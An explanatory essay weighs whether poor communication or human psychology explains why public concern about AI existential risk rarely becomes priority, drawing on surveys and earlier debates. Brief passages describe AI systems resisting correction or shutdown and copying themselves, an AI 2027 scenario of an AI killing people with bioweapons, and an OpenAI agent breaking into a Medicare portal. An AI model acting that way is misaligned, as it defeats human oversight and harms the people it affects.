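# Why Warnings About AI Existential Risk Move People So Little: Poor Communication or Human Psychology

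## The two explanations and the steps from warning to action

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. Companies are building systems that make plans and carry them out with little supervision, but nobody has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for a great many goals, so a system whose goals were slightly wrong might gather these things and resist correction. People might be unable to stop it if it were much more capable than they are. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* breaks this argument into separate claims, so that a listener who disagrees can tell which one to reject. Researchers differ widely on the odds. In a survey of researchers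 from the top AI conferences of 2015, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines one day outperform people at every task.

The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to reduce this risk, has been puzzled for years that the public does so little about it. Lack of worry no longer explains much. Wiblin (2026) observes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. This observation separates concern from salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked directly about a danger. Salience is how high they rank the issue when they must choose between problems or name the ones that matter most. Salience matters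 more politically, because officials and lobbyists largely settle policy among themselves when voters rank an issue low.

People in the community offer two explanations for why the public does little in response to the warnings. The Communication explanation is that the warnings were badly worded, badly aimed, too few or given by the wrong people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post, takes this view and complains that most outward communication has centred on catastrophe. A reader's comment at Transformer, a publication about AI, says the communication is poor because people in the field talk mainly to those who already agree with them and so never learn to reach anyone else. The Human-limits explanation is that people in general struggle to care about large, abstract or distant problems, however well anyone presents them.

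### Coming to care in four phases

In 2026, a newcomer to AI safety who argued that human limits explain the weak response to warnings drew on personal experience to describe four phases of coming to care about existential risk. In phase 1 a person has never heard of existential risk and would roll their eyes at it because it sounds like a cult. In phase 2 the person reads and watches many accounts of how AI might destroy humanity and finds them logical, but treats them as thought experiments. The newcomer contrasted this with climate change, which can make a person truly anxious in a hot flat in June. In phase 3 the person feels a sense of urgency and is comfortable enough with the subject to raise it with others. By phase 4 the person spends much of their time working or volunteering on the problem. Once the process has begun, caring and reading reinforce each other.

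Each step has different obstacles. To get from phase 1 to phase 2, people need accessible films and articles, and they have to get past the arguments they already have about AI, in which opponents talk about data centres and water while enthusiasts talk about business. Getting from phase 2 to phase 3 is harder, because people must want to make a sustained effort and be willing to look strange to their friends. Courses and local groups help. Getting from phase 3 to phase 4 seems to take mainly time.

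This account only partly supports the explanation based on human limits. Its remedies for phase 1 all involve better communication, such as more entertaining videos and messages that start from a grievance people already hold, like the threat to jobs. Human limits come in only at phase 2, where someone has followed the argument but feels nothing. The account also describes how someone becomes a campaigner, as remembered by a person who got most of the way, and those who stopped at phase 2 might name some other obstacle. It includes no phase in which an ordinary voter, with no plan to volunteer for anything, comes to rank AI above the cost of housing.

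One reader replied that the obstacle is simpler. Outside the circles that discuss AI risk, many people think AI is useless and bad for the environment, and that employers replace workers with it only because it is cheap. To them, extinction by AI is about as plausible as childhood toys coming to life and killing the family. Warnings won't move them until their beliefs about what AI can do change.

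### Earlier rounds of the argument

The psychological explanation is much older than the present campaigns. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gathered results from experimental psychology that might explain why people neglect threats to the whole species. One is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst possible, and many refuse even heavily subsidised insurance. Because nobody has lived through a human extinction, the same habit may lead people to underestimate that risk.

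A second result is scope insensitivity, which means that people's concern, or willingness to pay, tends to rise little or not at all as the number affected grows. When researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average was $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk of death raised the amount people offered about fourfold.

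Yudkowsky also discussed the bystander effect. In one experiment, smoke came under the door of a room, and 75% of people who were alone reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. On this view, people who ask why nobody is doing anything about an existential risk may likewise be judging the danger by how others react.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Yudkowsky noted that there were not yet any experiments on existential risk in particular, so the chapter extrapolates from studies involving birds and floods to human extinction. The smoke experiment is also an awkward fit, because smoke under a door is neither abstract nor distant. It shows that people take their cue from others even when the danger is in front of them. Yudkowsky repeats the standard advice that a victim in a crowd should pick out one bystander and ask that person for help,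 which is a change in the message.

In August 2022, Olivia Addy asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, why no one outside the movement cared about AI. Some replies pointed to human limits. People remember smaller versions of pandemics and nuclear war, such as Ebola and Hiroshima, but they had no such example for uncontrollable AI. Other replies pointed to communication. They said that the subject was associated with science fiction, that its spokesmen looked like computer enthusiasts who thought everyone should do more of what they did, and that it offered no counterpart to cutting carbon emissions. Another suggestion, which Addy had not considered before, was that people put the matter out of mind because they feel unable to help.

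Several replies disputed the premise. One cited a Swiss survey of 1,245 people in which 11% said they were very afraid of an artificial superintelligence and of robots taking power, and another 37% said they were a little afraid. Only 12% chose machines surpassing human intelligence as the AI risk that concerned them most. So a gap between concern and salience already existed in 2022, even when people compared AI risks only with each other and not with issues such as wages or health care.

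A few weeks later, *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* (2022) asked why wars and wildfires were fit topics for a television panel but AI safety was not. Its list of reasons mixes the two explanations. One is that people in earlier times also wrongly thought their own century was the most important, which gives listeners fair grounds for doubt. Another is that journalism and science communication were in crisis. The post also reported a rough consensus among effective altruists that blunt public talk about AI risk would cause social havoc. If that is accurate, part of the public's inaction can be explained without human psychology, because some people who could have warned the public chose not to.

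### The five steps

A warning has an effect only if it reaches a person who believes it, feels it, ranks it as important and acts on it. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, uses a similar sequence in which the risk is hard to bring up, to believe, to understand and to act on. Separating these steps helps because the two explanations are not equally strong at every step.

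The Communication explanation is almost the only one that applies at the first step. If warnings circulate on specialist forums in specialist vocabulary, most people never encounter them, whatever their psychology. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications* rates the general public as the most neglected audience.

Either explanation could account for people not believing the warnings. They may be put off by jargon, or take the messengers for cranks or salesmen for the AI companies. Human limits could also cause disbelief, since people have no past extinction to go by and, as PauseAI argues, find it painful to accept that nobody is in charge who will make everything all right.

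The Human-limits explanation is strongest on feeling. A person can accept that there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction and still feel little about it. A PauseAI guide adds that a superintelligent machine does not trigger the inborn fears that heights and large animals do. But the same guide advises campaigners to speak of friends and family instead of humanity, which makes sense only if wording can affect what people feel.

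Wiblin places the present failure at the ranking step, where people weigh AI risk against their other concerns. If human psychology is to blame, a vast and uncertain danger will nearly always rank below rent and illness, perhaps because people can only worry about so much. The communication explanation is that the warnings ranked low because nobody tied them to anything people already rank high.

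Action depends partly on efficacy, the belief that an action is available and would make a difference. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a 2026 protest in the Bay Area whose crowd would have fitted into a couple of commuter-train cars, in a city fond of protest. The small turnout might mean that the organisers had not reached ordinary people, or equally that thousands agreed with them but stayed at home because one more marcher seemed pointless.

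A campaign can do excellent work at one step and change almost nothing if most people are lost at other steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning reaches 90% of adults, 70% of those believe it, 30% of the believers feel it, 20% of these rank it high, and 10% of that last group act. Then about 0.4% of adults act, or four in a thousand. Reaching every adult would add less than one person in a thousand, while doubling the share of believers who feel the danger would double the number who act. Real people do not always take these steps in order, and some sign a petition because a friend asked and begin to care afterwards.

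### What would tell the explanations apart

If poor communication explains the weak response to warnings about AI, changing the message, messenger or reach should change public concern and the salience of the risk. If human psychology explains it, those changes should make little difference. The public should also neglect comparable threats, such as nuclear war, asteroids and climate change, in much the same way, no matter who gave the warnings or how well.

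When studies find that warnings have little effect, that alone is weak evidence that human psychology is the limit. The researchers may have tested only bad messages, or shown a good one for a few minutes when it would take years of exposure to work. Where most people are already worried, a survey question about worry also can't show much of an increase. Comparing AI with other threats is a more demanding test. If people once mobilised against a danger about as large and abstract as this one, the limit is not fixed, and the next step is to find out what was different that time. If warnings about AI move people less than warnings about comparable threats, a limit that applies to all of them cannot explain the difference.

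The Communication explanation can also be hard to refute, because its supporters disagree about what went wrong. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* objects to opening with catastrophe, while Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that the mistake was to soften the message. Alfour reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112 for a campaign that speaks openly of extinction, though lawmakers who agree to a briefing are not representative of the public. The disagreement matters for any test because the failure of a gentle message does not refute those who favor a blunt one, or vice versa. If supporters respond to every failure by proposing another wording, no experiment can refute their explanation.

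Confident pessimism about the public also deserves some suspicion. In *Distant disasters*, Schubert (2026) asks us to imagine the same catastrophic risks threatening a far-off civilisation that we could watch but not help. Schubert thinks most of us would expect that civilisation to cope better than we expect ourselves to, because many claims that our society will respond uselessly are meant to urge more action or express political discontent. Schubert has no data to support this thought experiment, but people who say the public cannot care about such risks are often trying to raise concern about them.

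Both explanations can also be true. When a short-sighted driver misses a small road sign, the driver's eyesight and the size of the sign are both to blame. In an example from Yudkowsky's own material, people rated an airport safety measure on a scale from 0 to 20. They gave an average of 10.4 to saving 150 lives and 13.6 to saving 98% of 150 lives, which is fewer. The result shows a flaw in how people weigh lives, but it also shows that a few words can raise support by about a third. If a good message can work around a psychological limit, the remaining question is how much of the lost response better communication can recover, and at which step.

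A third possibility is that many people have heard and understood the warning but found it unconvincing. Neither explanation leaves much room for them, since both treat inaction as a fault in the speaker or the listener. Some doubters come from inside the movement. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* uses psychology to explain belief in the risk, arguing that people overestimate remote dangers partly because it seems absurd to write down a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point. Yudkowsky's warning applies here too, that anyone who accuses opponents of a bias should first show that their facts are wrong. Unconvinced people also complicate the tests. They would be unmoved by every version of the message, just as the Human-limits explanation predicts, so if an experiment measures worry but not whether people believe the warning, their disagreement will look like a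 failure to feel.

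## How worried the public is, and how it ranks AI among other problems

Most American adults say they are worried that AI might endanger humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). This was soon after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents (AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

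These people fear different things. When Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing the harm. Someone who worries about terrorists using AI can sincerely say that it threatens human survival and still have little interest in whether machines will resist correction, the danger at the centre of the AI safety community's argument.

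People were already pessimistic about AI in daily life before the September warnings. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected the opposite, and Quinnipiac found little change from its March survey. The March survey also found that 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People also support strong measures, at least when a pollster proposes them. In September, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

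### How concern has changed since 2023

The longest American series comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. On 3 April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). By 20 November of that year, the figure was 43% in a sample of 1,989. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a figure of 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults, conducted with almost the same wording between 27 November and 3 December 2024. Concern fell gradually over about a year and a half, while AI systems were getting much better.

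Concern then rose among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The title of another YouGov article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, indicates that worry about AI was also growing in Britain in September 2026.

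YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% aren't directly comparable because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether it could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might express little concern to YouGov but still tell Quinnipiac that a threat is possible. Some of the 27-point difference is probably a real rise in concern, but these two polls can't show how much.

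### Where AI ranks

AI looks much less important once people have to weigh it against other problems. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, ran a series of surveys between December 2025 and March 2026. Its slides on the results, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, show AI in 29th place out of 39 issues, although AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year.

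*Polling as Propaganda*, from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, dismisses the slides as Democratic Party messaging. It points out that the last slide measures how far videos about AI raise support for Democrats, and that several questions force a choice between helping workers and enriching technology companies. These are fair complaints about the figures on what voters want the government to do. They do little to undermine the ranking, because a firm hoping to show that AI wins votes had no obvious reason to place it 29th. The claim that AI rose fastest deserves more caution, because it would suit such a firm better. An issue can also rise quickly from a very low start without becoming important.

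Other pollsters with no such interest found that AI ranked just as low. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about. Two percent named technology or AI, 27% named some aspect of the economy, and another 27% gave no answer.

Gallup's monthly question is broader still, since it asks for the most important problem facing the country and lets people name more than one. In its survey of 1–19 July, Gallup (2026) recorded under 1% for "advancement of computers/technology", the category nearest to AI. The figure was 1% in later readings. These figures may slightly understate worry about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to software could well answer "unemployment", though this would affect worry about jobs more than worry about extinction.

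The polls before the November midterm elections came after the September warnings, so they are a better guide to opinion late in the year. EconoTimes reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise found the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's October list. In the same poll, 30% of registered voters rated the building of data centres extremely important to their vote, against 47% for Iran. But people object to data centres for many local reasons, such as electricity bills, so this figure doesn't measure concern about extinction.

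PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all fifty states, found that on election day about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

Less is known about how people in other countries rank AI. In Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), people in 107 countries and areas mostly named the economy, work, governance and safety. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup polled about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, and that the United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first. The fieldwork ended almost a year before the September warnings, but the results suggest that Americans are not unusual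 in putting immediate problems first, even if the one they name most often is different.

### How the form of the question produces the gap

Much of the gap between how worried people say they are about AI and how much of a priority they make it comes from how pollsters ask. AI generally registers as a concern most often when pollsters ask about it directly, less often when people compare it with other dangers in a ranking or list, and least often when people answer an open-ended question with nothing to remind them of it.

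| What people had to do | Result for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control | about 80% | Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* |
| Say how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Say which issues are among the most important in their vote | 35% | AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 2026 |
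| Name one issue that candidates should talk about | 2% | Pew Research Center, July 2026 |
| Name the country's most important problem | under 1% | Gallup, July 2026 |

The two lowest figures are also the oldest, from July, so the September warnings might explain part of the drop, but they can't explain most of it. Quinnipiac's 73% and AP-NORC's 35% are only about two weeks apart, and the July figures would have to rise more than tenfold to reach even 35%.

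The top row shows how little a direct question can reveal about priorities. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters said lowering the cost of living should be one of the highest priorities for Congress. Although these two shares are similar, the October list of voting issues, with 35% for AI and 84% for the cost of living, shows that Americans care less about controlling AI than about prices.

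Pew's July survey included an experiment on how the question format affects which issues people name. Half of the sample (1,793 people) answered in their own words, and the other half (1,761 people) chose from a list of five issues or wrote in another. Healthcare made up 4% of answers in the first group and 19% in the second. The economy rose from 27% to 47%, and the share of people who gave no answer fell from 27% to 2%. Seeing an issue on a list can therefore multiply the number of people who pick it. AI was not on the list, and it did not appear among the write-in answers that Pew reported separately.

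So 2% probably understates how many people would put AI first if reminded of it. But even if listing AI raised its share as much as listing healthcare did, only about one person in ten would choose it. The unprompted figure is still useful because voters don't usually have a list of dangers in front of them.

Three-quarters of people can easily worry about a problem that almost none of them put first. As an invented example, suppose 100 people score their worry about each problem from 0 to 10. For AI, 38 give a 7, 35 give a 5, and 27 give a 2. A pollster who asks how concerned they are about AI will count 73 as concerned, even if almost all of them scored another problem higher.

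Of the 38 people who give AI a 7, 2 have no greater worry. Another 20 rank AI second, behind the cost of living, which they give an 8. The other 16 have at least three problems well ahead of AI, as do the 62 people who give AI a 5 or a 2. If the pollster asks for the single most important problem, 2 people name AI, and if the pollster asks for the three most important, 22 do, even though nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

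The example also shows that rank and worry can change independently. If prices settle and worry about the cost of living falls from 8 to 6 for those 20 people, 22 people will name AI first, though nobody fears it any more than before. A campaign that raises worry about AI from 5 to 6 for the 35 mildly worried people would make a third of the population more worried without changing the ranking. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that warnings have failed to worry people, because they may just be more worried about other things.

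### How much a stated worry means

Direct questions may also exaggerate concern. People tend to go along with whatever a question suggests, which survey researchers call agreement bias. Asking how concerned someone is about human extinction implies that there is something to be concerned about, and answering "not at all" can seem careless or ignorant. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer for someone who had not thought about the matter before, and it made up almost half of Quinnipiac's 73%.

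The Blue Rose slides seem to contain an example of this. In the firm's survey, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year, and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Taken literally, that makes little sense, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. The most likely explanation is that mentioning AI gave people a vivid reason to worry, and they responded to that reason.

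The same slides show that small changes in wording also affect people's answers. When Blue Rose asked about the long-term impact of AI on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Many people evidently don't have a settled opinion.

Stated beliefs about the likelihood of extinction are even harder to interpret. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes in 2023, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans actually expect aliens to exterminate humanity. Some may have been joking, and others may have used "somewhat likely" to mean that they could imagine it.

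Subtracting 25 from 44 doesn't correct for this, because the people who give careless answers about aliens may not be the ones who give careless answers about AI. Forcing people to choose works better. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens picked up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Of these, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change. In a 2023 survey, 70% had called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The comparison is rough because the surveys are two years apart and worded differently.

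At least some of this concern is real. If people were only being agreeable, those more familiar with AI should be no more worried than the rest, but they are more worried. In the 2023 YouGov survey, 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. In the late 2024 survey, concern was 36% overall but 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Worried people may read more about AI, or learning about it may make people worry, but in both cases the concern is more than politeness.

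I would put more weight on the 38% who were very concerned than on the 73%.

That is still roughly two in five adults, far more than the one in fifty who named technology or AI when Pew asked people for an issue.

### Which step is failing

Of the five steps from warning to action, these polls point most clearly to ranking as the one where most people drop out. Belief in the danger and some feeling about it are common, but most people who worry about AI don't put it first. The polls are less informative about the earlier steps. Nearly everyone gave Quinnipiac an answer, but the pollster's description of the danger was itself a warning, so the answers don't show how many people had heard one before. "Concerned" also doesn't distinguish believing that a danger exists from feeling something about it.

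Other problems rank as low as AI. In Pew's open-ended question, crime also got 2%, and education and the environment got 1% each, although all three have had campaigners, government departments and school lessons for decades. AI's 2% is therefore not good evidence that the AI safety community communicates unusually badly. Nor is it good evidence that people have a special difficulty with extinction, since crime is a concrete problem and ranks just as low. The shares are small mainly because so many people named the economy.

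Politicians seem to know that AI is a low priority for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure among the twelve policy areas surveyed. It is hard to vote on an issue when the parties offer no clear choice, so AI may stay low on the list for reasons that have little to do with wording or psychology.

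A low rank can also change quickly. In a conversation about a 2026 poll published by The Argument, an American political magazine, one speaker feared that AI would become a prominent issue only after a crisis. Another recalled that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in polls, but that the polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the right was gone.

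### What the split between liberals and conservatives implies

If people in general struggle to care about large and abstract dangers, liberals and conservatives should struggle about equally. Their levels of concern looked similar in 2023, but over the next three years concern rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed the same among conservatives. Human nature can't have changed in that time for only one group, so whatever held liberals' concern down in 2023 was not a fixed limit.

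The partisan split seems fairly new. A Clearer Thinking study in October 2025 found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that the demographic model explained only 8% of the variation between people. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about some technology ending the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The three questions differ, so the gap may not have grown as steadily as these figures suggest.

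Supporters of the Communication explanation could plausibly say that the warnings finally came from people whom liberals trust, or became associated with things liberals already disliked. But liberals may also have become more worried about AI partly because they had become more worried about problems in general. Saad found that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues in October 2026, when a Republican was president, whereas in 2023 the president was a Democrat.

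Supporters of the Human-limits explanation can also reply that taking opinions from one's own side is a human tendency, like checking how others react when a room fills with smoke. But this concedes a good deal, because if people worry when their own side worries, then it matters who gives the warning, and the AI safety community can partly choose the messenger.

The split between liberals and conservatives also concerns worry, which was never the weakest step. Comparing how high the two groups now rank AI would be a better test of the Human-limits explanation. If liberals' concern rose by 19 points but they still rank AI just as far below the cost of living, something other than a lack of worry is keeping its rank low.

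## People who are not convinced by the argument or by those making it

The quarter of American adults who told Quinnipiac that they had little or no concern about AI threatening human survival may not believe the warning. Both main explanations rest on the assumption that the risk is real and more concern is warranted. Many doubters reject that assumption for reasons they can state, and if they are right, neither explanation is needed to account for their lack of concern.

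### What doubters said in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people from universities, industry and public life signed it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looks at those who objected. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

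For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers briefly. Of the participants, 342 disagreed with the statement. One researcher sorted their comments into themes, and another reviewed the sorting and coded the comments again. A comment could count under several themes, but only for what it said, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying extinction.

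| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

People can give the most common reason for disagreeing and still believe the warning. Someone who puts climate change first, as many of the younger objectors did, may still think that AI could kill everyone. Only about 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, wrote that AI would not cause extinction. More people probably thought so without writing it, but disagreement with the statement is still a poor measure of disbelief.

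Many objectors attacked the comparison between AI and other great threats, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities concluded that such comparisons might provoke a backlash. The survey can't show that they do, because nobody saw a version of the sentence without the comparison. A person can also reject the comparison and remain just as worried about AI.

These answers date from 2023, and the researchers did not weight the sample to match the population. One respondent thought danger was far off because Siri could not reliably take dictation. That reasoning is less convincing now. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that AI systems have since found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and that a mathematician working with one proved the Riemann hypothesis. A repeat of the survey would probably find fewer people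 who think AI is weak. It might find more who distrust the people giving the warnings, a complaint that is missing from the 2023 themes but was common in the press by September 2026.

### Doubts about what AI can do

Some of the 2023 objections rest on mistakes that a good explanation could correct. Respondents wrote that a computer does only what someone programs it to do, or that it could not do harm without a body. But engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and a program can do damage through the internet or through people it pays. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some support to the Communication explanation, since the AI experts who knew least about safety ideas were also the least concerned. But their lack of concern may instead explain their lack of knowledge, because people who find an argument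 silly have little reason to study it.

Explanation has done less to persuade doubters who already knew the argument. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists predictions by Pinker, a psychologist, that later events proved wrong. In a 2022 debate about language models that could not add one trophy to two, Alexander expected larger models to get over such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, also underestimated AI. According to Williams, a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one that July. New evidence about AI changed expectations that argument had not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts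 and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

Progress in AI has not removed other doubts. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. A machine that proves theorems might therefore still need years of trial and error to develop a weapon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a rival species.

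Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says that when researchers speak of a model's goal, they are describing a regular pattern in its output, and that they are wrong when they treat this pattern as a cause that could produce further goals such as self-preservation. This is a serious objection to stories about malevolent machines, but a system that reliably acted to keep itself running could be dangerous without wanting anything. Whether AI systems do this is a question for experiments, and rewording the warning can't answer it.

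### Doubts about how extinction would happen

Many doubters accept that AI will become very capable but can't see how it would kill everyone. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that believers start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that the dangers of AI are real but calls most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligent machines eventually but has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a machine with the motive and the intelligence to kill everyone would do it.

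The probability of a story falls quickly as uncertain steps are added. If a story has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 12%. Believers can reply that any one story is only an example of how catastrophe could happen. If there were twenty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can talk past each other, since doubters multiply the probabilities along one route while believers combine the chances of many routes.

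Warnings can be criticized for being either too vague or too specific. One reader of a 2023 article about the CAIS statement complained that none of the warnings specified what AI would do. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, is highly specific. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by quoting that passage to ridicule it. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true, since each added detail could be wrong.

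Clearer writing can separate the claims the argument needs from those that only illustrate it, but it probably can't convince a doubter that the necessary claims are likely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts for eight weeks in spring 2023. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would change their forecasts if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown.

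### Doubts about the people giving the warnings

A person who can't check the argument has to decide whether to trust whoever is making it. In Undark in 2023, the law professor Ryan Calo gave two reasons why AI companies might benefit from talk of extinction. Discussing a hypothetical threat costs them less than fixing biased or error-prone products, and saying a technology could end humanity makes it sound worth buying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

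*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by Alexander (2026), answers with evidence that the warnings are sincere. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed or he had worked in the industry. Jacob Coxon, whose public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew enormous attention, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

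This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies are lying, but Calo, Serazio, Seymour and Marcus don't think that. Calo believes most of the signatories were genuinely concerned, and Jacobin accepts that Coxon spoke in good faith. The critics object to the effect of the warnings, which a sincere speaker can produce without meaning to. Marcus argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer because investors put in billions more each time. None of them offers a way to separate the money the warnings attracted from the money that came because the products worked.

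Even if the warnings did attract investors, they could still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A profit motive is a reason to give their word less weight, though, so distrust is reasonable in someone who has nothing else to go on. Better communication could reduce this doubt more than the others, because the AI safety community can put forward people with no stake in the companies, but it can't remove the doubt completely. Coxon had left the industry and said outright that the warning was not a marketing stunt, yet Serazio still counted it as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

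Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Calo argues that money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to speculative future risks is lost to concrete present ones, and reads the word "priority" in the CAIS statement as conceding this. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the companies' effect on the environment the greater threat. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real security danger was mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse.

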